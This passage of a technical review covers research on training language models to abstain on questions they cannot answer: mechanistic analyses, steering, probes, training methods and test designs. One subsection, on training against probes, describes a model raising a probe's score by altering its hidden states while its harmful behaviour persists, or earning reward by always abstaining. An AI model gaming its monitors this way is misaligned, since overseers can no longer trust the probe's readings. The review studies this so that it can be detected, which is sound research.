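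They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or lacked a document needed to work it out. The sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

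The final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the margin splits into a contribution from each. To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each one a scaling factor between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They tuned these factors to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all factors towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. Components whose factors stayed high in the run that pushed towards 0 promote answering, and those whose factors stayed low in the run that pushed towards 1 promote abstention. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of each model's components.

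The components that promote answering tend to act earlier. Even when a model eventually abstained, the margin moved towards answering through about 80% of the layers and dropped sharply only after that. The late signals for abstention are often too weak to reverse the decision. Making them up to three times stronger reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised abstention on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Even when these signals were made 1,000 times stronger than normal, the models answered some unanswerable questions.

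Weak abstention signals can't be the whole explanation, because the same models wrongly abstained on 32% of answerable questions. Removing the components that promote answering also made the models answer more often, not less. These components seem to help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions as well as promote answering.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide whether to abstain based on the contributions of these components. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 points more than using the sign of the margin, and cut abstention on answerable questions from 32% to 13%. A network that used the same number of randomly chosen components got 69%. HaMI, a good existing detector that uses full hidden states, got 79%, about 2 points below the new network. The language model stayed unchanged. A developer could use the network's decisions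 as labels for abstention training, but the study didn't try this.

The study shows more about unanswerable questions than about missing knowledge. A passage without the answer gives the model visible evidence that it should abstain, but a question about Kalai's birthday looks just like one about a famous person's and differs only in what the model has learned. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions.

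### Steering abstention and its overlap with safety refusal

Kumaran and colleagues changed how often a model abstained by adding a vector to its hidden states, a technique called steering. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used 64 pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. They took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as an abstention direction, and computed similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests.

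In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction in the middle layers increased abstention, and subtracting it reduced it. Random directions had no clear effect. Adding the direction also increased over-abstention, so steering changes the model's general willingness to answer. As in the previous study, the test of "missing knowledge" is limited because it used invented subjects rather than real facts the model hadn't learned.

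The directions also affected one another. Qwen3-4B originally expressed uncertainty when asked who played a character who doesn't exist, but it made up an actress after the researchers subtracted the direction for safety refusal. A developer who weakens safety refusals may therefore also cause more guessing.

Studies disagree about how similar a model's internal directions for abstention and safety refusal are. Itai and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.19, which is close to unrelated. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. Part of the gap is probably due to Son, Kim and colleagues' prompts, which used the same topic and wording for both kinds of request, for example asking for the phone number of an invented person or of a real private one. They also reported the layer where the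 directions agreed most, while Itai and colleagues compared the layers where each direction had the strongest effect.

A probe trained to recognize requests that call for a safety refusal was 80% to 86% accurate at recognizing questions that call for abstention. A probe trained on abstention was only 58% to 63% accurate at recognizing requests that call for a refusal. The refusal and abstention signals separated most clearly in the last layers, where their shared part favoured words such as "sorry" and the difference between them distinguished words about available information from words about law and privacy.

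The order of training mattered too. When Son and colleagues taught safety refusal before abstention, the models lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. The reverse order preserved both. With either order, developers should include safety refusals in the tests they run after abstention training.

### When training changes what the probe measures

The risk depends on how training uses the probe. GeoDe uses it to select examples before training, so the model can't affect the selection. If the probe's score is part of the loss or reward, training can improve the score by changing the model's hidden states without changing its behavior.

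*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) showed this with harmful replies. When the probe stayed fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the replies stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on lying, training against updated probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes still detected dishonesty afterwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

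Even when the probe was updated, the models trained against harmfulness rarely declined outright and often wrote garbled text or changed the subject. A probe's score doesn't specify what the reply should be, so training for abstention would also need to reward the words "I don't know".

Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes selected revisions just as well from the trained model's hidden states, but the researchers warn that longer training might change this. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also keeps its scorer fixed, so that the reward doesn't shift during training.

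If a probe runs on a frozen copy of the model and reads only the question, its result for each question never changes, and the model in training can't manipulate it. But like a fixed label, that result can become outdated as the model learns or forgets facts. Probing the hidden states of the model in training avoids this, but if the model is rewarded for agreeing with the probe, it could earn the reward by making every question look unknown and always abstaining.

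Even ordinary training can make a probe less reliable. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, using probes for judgments about who wrote a text. At the position where the model forms its answer, probes fitted to one version worked only partly on the other. In four of six model families, even newly fitted probes worked less well there after training on at least one set of texts. A developer who wants to keep using a probe should therefore fit a new one to the trained model and check it on fresh questions. The model should have to answer every question in this check, so that abstentions don't hide its errors.

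## Testing whether abstention follows knowledge or the look of the question

A model that abstains on the right questions may be reacting to whether it can recall the answer. It may instead have learned that questions with rare names, certain topics or odd wording usually call for "I don't know", and may say so even when it could have answered.

Asked for Kalai's birthday, a model would abstain whether it goes by what it has learned or by how obscure the question looks. The two kinds of model would differ on an obscure person whose birthday the model has learned, and on a celebrity whose birthday it hasn't. A model that goes by the look of the question would abstain needlessly on the obscure person and give a wrong date for the celebrity.

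Name recognition falls between these two explanations. It depends on more than wording, because a model can recognize a name only if it has learned something about it. But a model can recognize a person and still lack the fact the user wants. Much of the evidence concerns this middle case.

### Why ordinary test sets cannot separate them

Suppose a model answers 45 of 50 science questions correctly but only 5 of 50 history questions. If it learns to abstain on all history questions, it avoids 45 of its 50 errors and loses 5 correct answers. Its score at L = 1 rises from 0 to 40, even though its decision to abstain depends only on the subject and not on whether it knows the answer. Fresh test questions from the same two subjects won't reveal this, because abstaining by subject works equally well on them.

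*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such shortcuts in common datasets. In many of ParaRel's subject areas, Llama 3 8B gets nearly all or nearly none of the questions right, so the subject alone predicts most errors. ParaRel is also one of the main datasets in the R-Tuning experiments, so some of the abstention there may have followed the subject. The question format is another clue, since guessing between two options succeeds half the time. A faulty answer key can also create a shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors, and a model can learn to predict errors on similar questions.

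Their remedy is to estimate how well the question alone predicts errors and subtract that from the full result:

contribution of the model's knowledge ≈ score using all information − score using only the question

By this measure, existing methods for predicting errors depend heavily on the question. But the subtraction is strict, because the formula attributes all overlap to the question. For example, rare names are easy to spot, and questions about them are also hard to answer.

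Invented questions can also be recognized by their wording. Meng and colleagues included 240 questions without a supported answer in their test, Know2Guess. Some ask about invented people or events, some assume a link that no source supports, and some leave out necessary information. They trained a simple classifier that uses only fragments of words and short phrases. On new questions, it separated unanswerable from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" helped it identify the unanswerable ones.

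Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question in the test portion, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B did much better, abstaining on 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones. This doesn't prove that the model checks its knowledge, because wording alone separates the two kinds of question so well. Meng and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own test.

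### What unfamiliar training examples teach

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* offers an explanation of what a model learns from questions it can't answer. When a training question is familiar, the model can reduce its loss by linking the question to something it already knows. When the question is unfamiliar, it has no such link, so it learns one "blind guess" that fits the unfamiliar examples as a group:

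blind guess = the distribution P that minimizes Σ loss(P, target i)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples. With the standard fine-tuning loss, the best blind guess is the mix of targets in those examples. If those targets are all "I don't know", the model should later abstain on unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They trained one model on questions whose correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. The second model's training set had the same even spread for familiar questions, but half of the unfamiliar questions had the target B and half had C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

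They then trained three models on TriviaQA. The first was trained only on true answers, the second had "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, and the third had the same number of "I don't know" targets assigned to questions at random. The second model abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the third model's abstention rate didn't vary with familiarity. It therefore matters which questions have "I don't know" as the target, not just how many.

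Reinforcement learning gave a similar pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained on them when abstaining scored 0. In the second case, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 60% likely to be correct.

These experiments show that abstention can follow familiarity, measured by how well the original model answers, but they don't control for the look of the question. Questions that Llama 2 gets wrong probably also contain rarer names and come from harder subjects, so a model could pick out many of them without trying to recall the answer.

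### How a familiar name switches abstention off

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside models for signs that they recognize a name. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. Across all four categories, some of the model's internal features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to "Turquoise Submarine" as a Beatles song, while a "known" feature responded to the real names, "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".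 These names look ordinary, so the features must depend on what the model has learned about particular names.

The features also affect whether the model abstains. The researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model abstained on nearly all of them, and when they removed the feature from the weights, abstention fell sharply. Strengthening the feature also made the model abstain on a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

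The "unknown" feature works partly by reducing how much later layers attend to the name, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve facts associated with it. The researchers found the features in the base model, before any chat training. Abstention training therefore seems to connect "I don't know" to a recognition signal that already exists.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, has a similar mechanism in which abstention appears to be the default. Features for "can't answer" activate whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it has no record of him. If researchers strengthen its "known answer" features, it names a sport, apparently at random.

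This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model names a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features are weakly active on his name, and suppressing them strongly enough makes the model abstain. But this account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model abstain when asked about Michael Jordan.

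Models may also have a signal that depends on more than the name. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the answer, that separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as the unknown cause of a fire. But a feature that responded only to obscure subjects would also predict errors, so this result doesn't establish whether the model detects that it lacks a particular fact.

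### Errors about familiar people

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* provides the most direct test of whether abstention training catches errors about familiar subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues divided a model's errors by whether they rest on a strong association with the subject. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago has learned a real link between Obama and the city, but wrongly uses it to answer a question about his birthplace. No such link exists when the model names a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about.

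Their data covered 12,293 incomplete sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, which Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed. To classify an error, they blocked the model's attention from the end of the sentence to the person's name and compared its predictions before (P) and after (Q). The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × Σ P × log(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q × log(Q ÷ M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

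The sums cover all possible next tokens. If the probability of one token falls from 80% to 30% and a single other token gains the difference, the divergence is 0.13. If the predictions don't change, the divergence is 0, which means the name had no effect on them. Errors with a divergence above the average for correct answers counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated. This cut-off is high, so the unassociated group probably includes some errors that depended partly on the name.

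Llama completed 3,506 sentences correctly, and made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors relabelled as abstentions and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. They tested the fine-tuned model on 200 examples of each kind.

The model abstained on 82% of new unassociated errors, but on only 28% of associated ones. It also abstained on 29.5% of questions it had originally answered correctly. So when a strong association produced the original answer, the model was no more likely to abstain if that answer was wrong than if it was correct. Training on 1,000 associated errors instead hardly helped, as the model then abstained on 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

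Training on unassociated errors is still useful. If the rates above held for the whole dataset, wrong answers would fall from 71% to about 19% of all questions, and correct answers from 29% to 20%. But associated errors would rise as a share of wrong answers, from 16% to about 43%.

Probes and simpler signals failed on the same errors. The next table gives the AUROC for telling Llama's errors from its correct answers.

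| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row uses page views, which measure how popular a person is and contain no information about the model. Page views still detect unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states do, so much of a probe's success on these errors could come from recognizing obscure people.

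Associated errors are harder because they concern the same people as correct answers. Among the least popular people, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors may be common in practice if users ask mostly about well-known people.

The hidden states may also explain why training on associated errors transfers poorly. In the later layers, unassociated errors resemble one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, so one general rule can cover many of them. Correct answers and associated errors are much more varied, with an average similarity of about 0.2 within each group, and the two groups overlap almost completely.

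Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is true. The evidence supports this for the errors they studied, with two reservations. First, they used attention to define the groups, so the difference in attention was partly built in, as they acknowledge. Second, a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors is detecting something that page views don't measure. This could be a weak sign of truth or the type of question if, for example, the model gets birth dates wrong more often than spouses.

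### Does a model predict its own errors better than an outsider?

If a model has private information about what it knows, it should predict its own errors better than another model can. Labels made from its own answers should also work better than labels from another model.

Cheng and colleagues tried such a swap, and Llama 2 7B lost many correct answers when trained on another model's labels. But those labels also contained more abstentions. To allow for this, one can divide the odds that Llama abstained on questions it didn't know by the odds that it abstained on questions it did. The published rates give a ratio of about 7 with its own labels, 8 with Mistral's and 7 with Baichuan2's. These figures are imprecise because of rounding, but the swap seems to have changed how often Llama abstained much more than how well it chose which questions to abstain on. This suggests that much of what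 it learned was which questions are difficult for all the models.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the model's answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

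The figures without the answer are weaker evidence than they appear, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU correctly and a predictor that always predicted "correct" would be about as accurate. By this measure, neither model had learned to tell which questions Llama would answer correctly.

A more convincing result came from training one Qwen3-8B predictor on the graded answers of eight models. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, compared with 0.86 for a predictor trained only on Llama's answers, so the other models' results evidently helped predict Llama's errors. Xiao and colleagues conclude that judging correctness is largely a skill that carries over between models, not a form of introspection.

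*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a similar result for behavior in general. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to judge claims about how a model would behave under changed conditions. After training on the same data, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own.

The best reply comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which points out that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In its data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. An outside model that could detect only whether its own answers were right would therefore correctly predict the other model's success or failure about 80% of the time. This overlap can hide any private information that the other model has.

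Probes were trained to predict the success of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using either the model's own hidden states or another model's. Over all test questions, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. Gemma was the exception, but its states were also the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may contain more information about the questions.

The result changed when the researchers looked only at test questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%. The advantage grew in the later layers, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts. There was no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because success there depends less on having stored a particular fact.

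This is good evidence that models have some private information about their factual knowledge, but its value is hard to judge. All the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full test. The selection also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any sign of its own success now leads to the wrong prediction. Finally, a signal that a probe can read may not affect when the model abstains.

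### Why familiarity is still worth using

Even if trained abstention mostly follows familiarity, it can prevent many errors. About 84% of Llama's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data were unassociated, and abstention training prevented most errors of that kind. A developer who mainly expects questions about obscure people may need little beyond this training.

The familiarity signal is also partly specific to each model. Ferrando and colleagues checked the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were more active on these titles, and the "known" features were less active. A fixed list of rare words or difficult topics couldn't adjust to each model this way.

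An outsider's success at predicting a model's errors doesn't prove that the model ignores its own knowledge. A teacher may predict which questions a student will miss as well as the student can, even though the student tries to remember each answer. In models that had not been trained to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model's confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's topic or wording did.

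Familiarity is a flawed basis for abstention because it applies to a name or subject, while the user asks about a fact. Relying on it causes models to abstain on known facts about obscure people and give wrong answers about famous ones. A developer can find out how serious the problem is only with tests that separate familiarity with the subject from knowledge of the fact.

### Tests that separate the explanations

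Each test compares the questions a model declines with the ones it can answer, so the developer also has to make it answer the questions it declined. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* uses an index that estimates the rank correlation between the chance of abstaining and the chance of being wrong. The estimate comes from counting right and wrong answers separately for the questions the model first answered and those it declined. When the researchers used prompts to make five models more or less cautious, the share of correct answers changed by about 80% on average and the index by about 18%, so the index depends much less on how cautious the model is.

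A high index doesn't by itself show that abstention follows knowledge, because popularity also predicts errors. The following comparisons can help to separate them.

| Test | If abstention follows knowledge | If it follows the look |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity-only baseline | The model avoids more errors than a popularity rule | The rule does as well |
| Swapped labels | The model's own labels work better | Another model's labels work as well |
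| Facts about the same person | It abstains mostly on the unknown facts | It abstains equally on both |
| Invented names | It still answers what it knows about obscure real names | It abstains on both |

To build a popularity-only baseline, the developer ranks the test questions by their subjects' page views and withholds answers about the least popular subjects until the share of questions answered matches the trained model's. If this rule leaves no more errors than the trained model does, the training has not improved abstention beyond what page views alone allow. A stronger baseline would also use the question's topic and format, along with a classifier that uses only the wording.

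The developer can also fit

P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × log(page views) + b₂ × success rate

The success rate is the share of sampled answers that the original model got right. If b₂ is clearly negative, the model abstains less often on questions it can answer, even when the subjects are equally popular. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a name appears in the training text, so a small effect could still come from familiarity with the name.

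In a swapped-label test, the developer trains one copy of the model on its own labels and another on labels from a different model of similar ability. Both sets need the same questions and the same share of abstentions, which Cheng and colleagues' sets didn't have. The useful test questions are those that only one of the two models can answer. If the models agree on 80% of questions, a test of 2,000 contains about 400 of these. If abstention follows knowledge, the copy trained on its own labels should abstain less than the other copy on the questions it can answer and more on those only the other model can.

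One test compares questions about the same person, some that the model can answer and some that it can't. Because the name stays the same, familiarity with it can't explain any difference in how often the model abstains. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments don't provide this comparison, because they classified each name as a whole as known or unknown and dropped the cases in between.

The developer also needs to balance the kind of fact, since a model may learn to abstain on all birth dates. Suppose the model knows Ann's birthplace but not her spouse, and Ben's spouse but not his birthplace. With many such pairs, the developer can compare average abstention on known and unknown facts that cover the same people and the same kinds of question. If the model abstains on 25% of the known facts and 55% of the unknown ones, the 30-point difference reflects something about the particular facts.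 If it abstains on 40% of both, it is reacting only to the person and the kind of question.

### Invented names

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a test from more than 60,000 terms and names that don't exist. They made the terms by blending and swapping words, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For names, they joined a common pattern such as "Methods in" to a rarer phrase such as "Intelligent Human". They then discarded anything that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

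No model can know a fact about something that doesn't exist, so any difference in how often a model abstains on different questions about the same invented term must come from the wording. The table shows how often four models failed to abstain on questions about invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
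| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always recognized that an invented term didn't exist when asked directly, but when asked what the term meant, it gave a meaning about a third of the time. This difference is clear evidence that the form of the question affects abstention separately from knowledge. The meaning of an invented term, unlike a date, is easy to guess from its parts.

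A model that often abstains on invented concepts may just be cautious in general. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most reliably on invented concepts, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.76) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.32).

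Jung and Gonen suggest substituting invented concepts for rare ones, which is reasonable for estimating how often a model will make something up. But the correlation between the two doesn't show why models treat them alike. Models may lack facts about the rare concepts, or they may react to any unusual name. A developer can find out by adding questions about rare real concepts that the original model answers correctly in nearly every sample. A model that abstains based on what it knows should answer these and abstain on questions about invented concepts.

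The invented names must also look like the real ones. Human raters found the invented terms as plausible and specific as rare real terms, but judged the invented names of events and works less specific. Before using the test, the developer should check that a classifier based on wording can't separate the two groups, as one could in Know2Guess. It is also worth reading some of the abstentions, since about 17% of a sample of 64 also contained false or invented information.

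### Confident false beliefs

The hardest test uses wrong answers that the model gives nearly every time. The developer collects questions for which at least nine of ten sampled answers give the same wrong answer, and an equal number of questions for which at least nine of ten are correct. The two groups should have similar topics, formats and popularity. The developer then compares how often the trained model abstains on each group.

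If a model abstains as often on questions where it has learned an error as on questions where it has learned a correct fact, its abstentions follow how firmly it recalls an answer, not whether the answer is true. This doesn't mean that it relies on the look of the question. It may recall the errors and the facts in the same way, and raising the penalty for wrong answers or moving the cut-off for abstaining would then remove correct answers along with the errors. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against outside sources, for example with a search tool or a fact-checking system.

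## Testing on subjects and formats absent from training

A model that abstains sensibly on new questions from its training datasets may stop doing so when the subject, the question format or the rest of the prompt changes. Zhang and colleagues, who developed R-Tuning, claimed that the ability to abstain would carry over. They called it a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on a particular task and improves when a model trains on several tasks at once.

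### Is abstention a general skill?

Zhang and colleagues trained on half of the subjects in ParaRel and MMLU and tested on the other half. The table shows average precision on the unseen subjects, first after R-Tuning and then after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.694 / 0.684 | 0.746 / 0.781 | 0.773 / 0.641 |
| MMLU | 0.248 / 0.261 | 0.687 / 0.664 | 0.774 / 0.674 |

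R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons. The only large gains were at 13B. On ParaRel, the 13B baseline is weak, since ordinary fine-tuning scored much lower with the 13B model than with the 7B model. A version of R-Tuning trained on five datasets together also beat ordinary fine-tuning on a sixth, HaluEval-QA.

Average precision doesn't measure how often the model abstains, so a model could rank its answers well on a new subject and still withhold nearly all of them. The score also rises when the model simply gets more questions right.

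Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Tuning on questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer. The trained models abstained on 87% to 99% of them, compared with 2% to 28% for the original models, even though the original models' prompt allowed abstention. This shows that the trained models abstain on kinds of question they never saw in training. But the published table covers only unanswerable questions, on which a model that always abstained would score 100%, so the result can't establish that the trained models abstain selectively.

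Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, tested a method much like R-Tuning's replace format. For ChatGPT on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending, the method's decisions about whether to answer were right 75% of the time, the highest rate of any method compared. But it needs a set of graded questions to train on, and Feng and colleagues warned that methods of this kind may not carry over to other subjects. According to the survey by Wen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, its appendix showed that the training struggled to carry over to other domains and models. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning teaches abstention as a general skill.

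### Seven methods, one training set, four tests

*KARL* offers the most useful comparison because it reports the rates of correct answers, wrong answers, and abstentions. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with six methods and also tested the original model with a prompt that invited abstention. The other three tests were TriviaQA (easier general questions), BioASQ (biomedicine), and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Results appear as correct / wrong / abstained, in percent, and some don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

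| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 39 / 55 / 6 | 72 / 27 / 1 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 82 / 18 / 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40 / 60 / 0 | 70 / 30 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 | 78 / 22 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 25 / 18 / 57 | 55 / 9 / 36 | 28 / 7 / 66 | 10 / 2 / 88 |
| RLKF | 29 / 41 / 31 | 58 / 19 / 23 | 43 / 29 / 28 | 55 / 40 / 5 |
| Binary reward | 56 / 44 / 0 | 77 / 23 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 | 82 / 18 / 0 |
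| Ternary reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 61 / 6 / 32 | 39 / 4 / 57 | 72 / 10 / 18 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 68 / 9 / 24 | 58 / 10 / 33 | 80 / 11 / 9 |

On ARC-Challenge, the R-Tuning model abstained on 87.8% of the questions, although the original model answered 81.7% of all the questions correctly. The R-Tuning model therefore declined many questions that the original model got right, amounting to at least 69.5% of the full set. Its abstentions also had little to do with which answers were right, since it was correct on 84% of the questions it did answer, hardly more than the original model's 82% on the full set.

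The same model was selective on the open questions in BioASQ, where the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 56% to 81%. The change of format is therefore a likely cause of the failure. The model learned to abstain on Natural Questions, which doesn't list answer options, so it may treat a list of options as unfamiliar. This would fit Kang and colleagues' finding that models fall back on the training targets for unfamiliar questions, because many of those targets were abstentions. But ARC also differs in subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of format. Asking the same science questions without the options would isolate it.

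RLKF failed differently. On ARC, the model hardly abstained, and its wrong answers rose from 18% to 40%, which suggests that training had made it worse at answering in this format. With Qwen2.5 7B, RLKF raised abstention on Natural Questions from 33% to 43%. On TriviaQA, however, abstention fell from 17% to 2% and wrong answers rose from 33% to 57%. A developer who tested only on Natural Questions would have concluded that the model had become more cautious.

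The ternary reward transferred much better. The Llama model trained with it abstained on 54%, 32%, 57% and 18% of the questions in the four tests. The original model had failed to answer 61%, 28%, 44% and 18% correctly, so the trained model's abstention rate roughly followed the difficulty of the test, even in the new format.

The next table gives the scores at L = 1 and L = 3.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
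|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −17 / −127 | 45 / −10 | 12 / −76 | 64 / 28 |
| R-Tuning | 6 / −30 | 47 / 29 | 21 / 8 | 8 / 5 |
| Binary reward | 13 / −75 | 54 / 7 | 32 / −36 | 65 / 30 |
| Ternary reward | 23 / 0 | 55 / 43 | 35 / 27 | 62 / 42 |
| KARL | 26 / −7 | 59 / 42 | 48 / 29 | 69 / 47 |

KARL scores best on every test at L = 1, but at L = 3 it and the ternary reward score similarly. With Qwen, KARL's lead at L = 1 on the three new datasets shrinks to between 1 and 4 points, and at L = 3 the ternary reward scores higher on all four tests. On BioASQ, for example, the ternary reward scores 4 and KARL scores −22. This fits KARL's reward, which encourages the model to answer even when its chance of being right is fairly low.

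KARL ran all the baselines itself, and at least one differs from the original method. Its RLKF baseline used DPO, while Xu and colleagues used a reward model and PPO, so the poor RLKF results may not apply to the original version.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the ternary reward raised Llama's abstention rate from 2% to 28%. Correct answers fell from 64% to 53%, which the KARL paper treats as a sign of instability. But wrong answers fell further, from 34% to 19%, so the score at L = 1 rose from 31 to 35. On grade-school mathematics, where the model was already right 84% of the time, it abstained on only 3% of the problems.

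### Questions that come with documents

Many products search for documents and put them in the prompt. A model whose abstention training included no documents then has to determine both whether the documents contain the answer and whether it could answer correctly without them.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 300 questions. They first identified the questions it could usually answer on its own, then added documents. The table gives abstention rates on known and unknown questions, calculated from the published results. The last row shows a model trained to abstain on unknown questions, using prompts that contained irrelevant documents.

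| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 5% | 36% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 11% / 28% | 68% / 76% | 7% / 7% |
| With irrelevant documents | 4% / 17% | 27% / 58% | 17% / 29% |

Irrelevant documents in the prompt made the untrained model abstain on a third of the questions it could answer, and about as often on those it couldn't. R-Tuning roughly doubled both rates, but barely improved the model's choice of which questions to abstain on. Training with irrelevant documents in the prompt did improve that choice, and the model's abstention rate was 31 percentage points higher on unknown questions than on known ones.

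After that training, the model abstained on 23% of the questions when one of the ten documents contained the answer, while the untrained model answered all of them. Zhou and colleagues also trained versions with a useful document in every prompt and an answer as every target, and these never abstained in any of the three settings. A training set for such a product therefore needs both kinds of prompt, with abstention as the target only when neither the documents nor the model can supply the answer. The proportions need testing too, because one version trained on such a mix abstained on only 6% of questions when all ten documents were irrelevant.

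### Do trained models choose better, or only abstain more?

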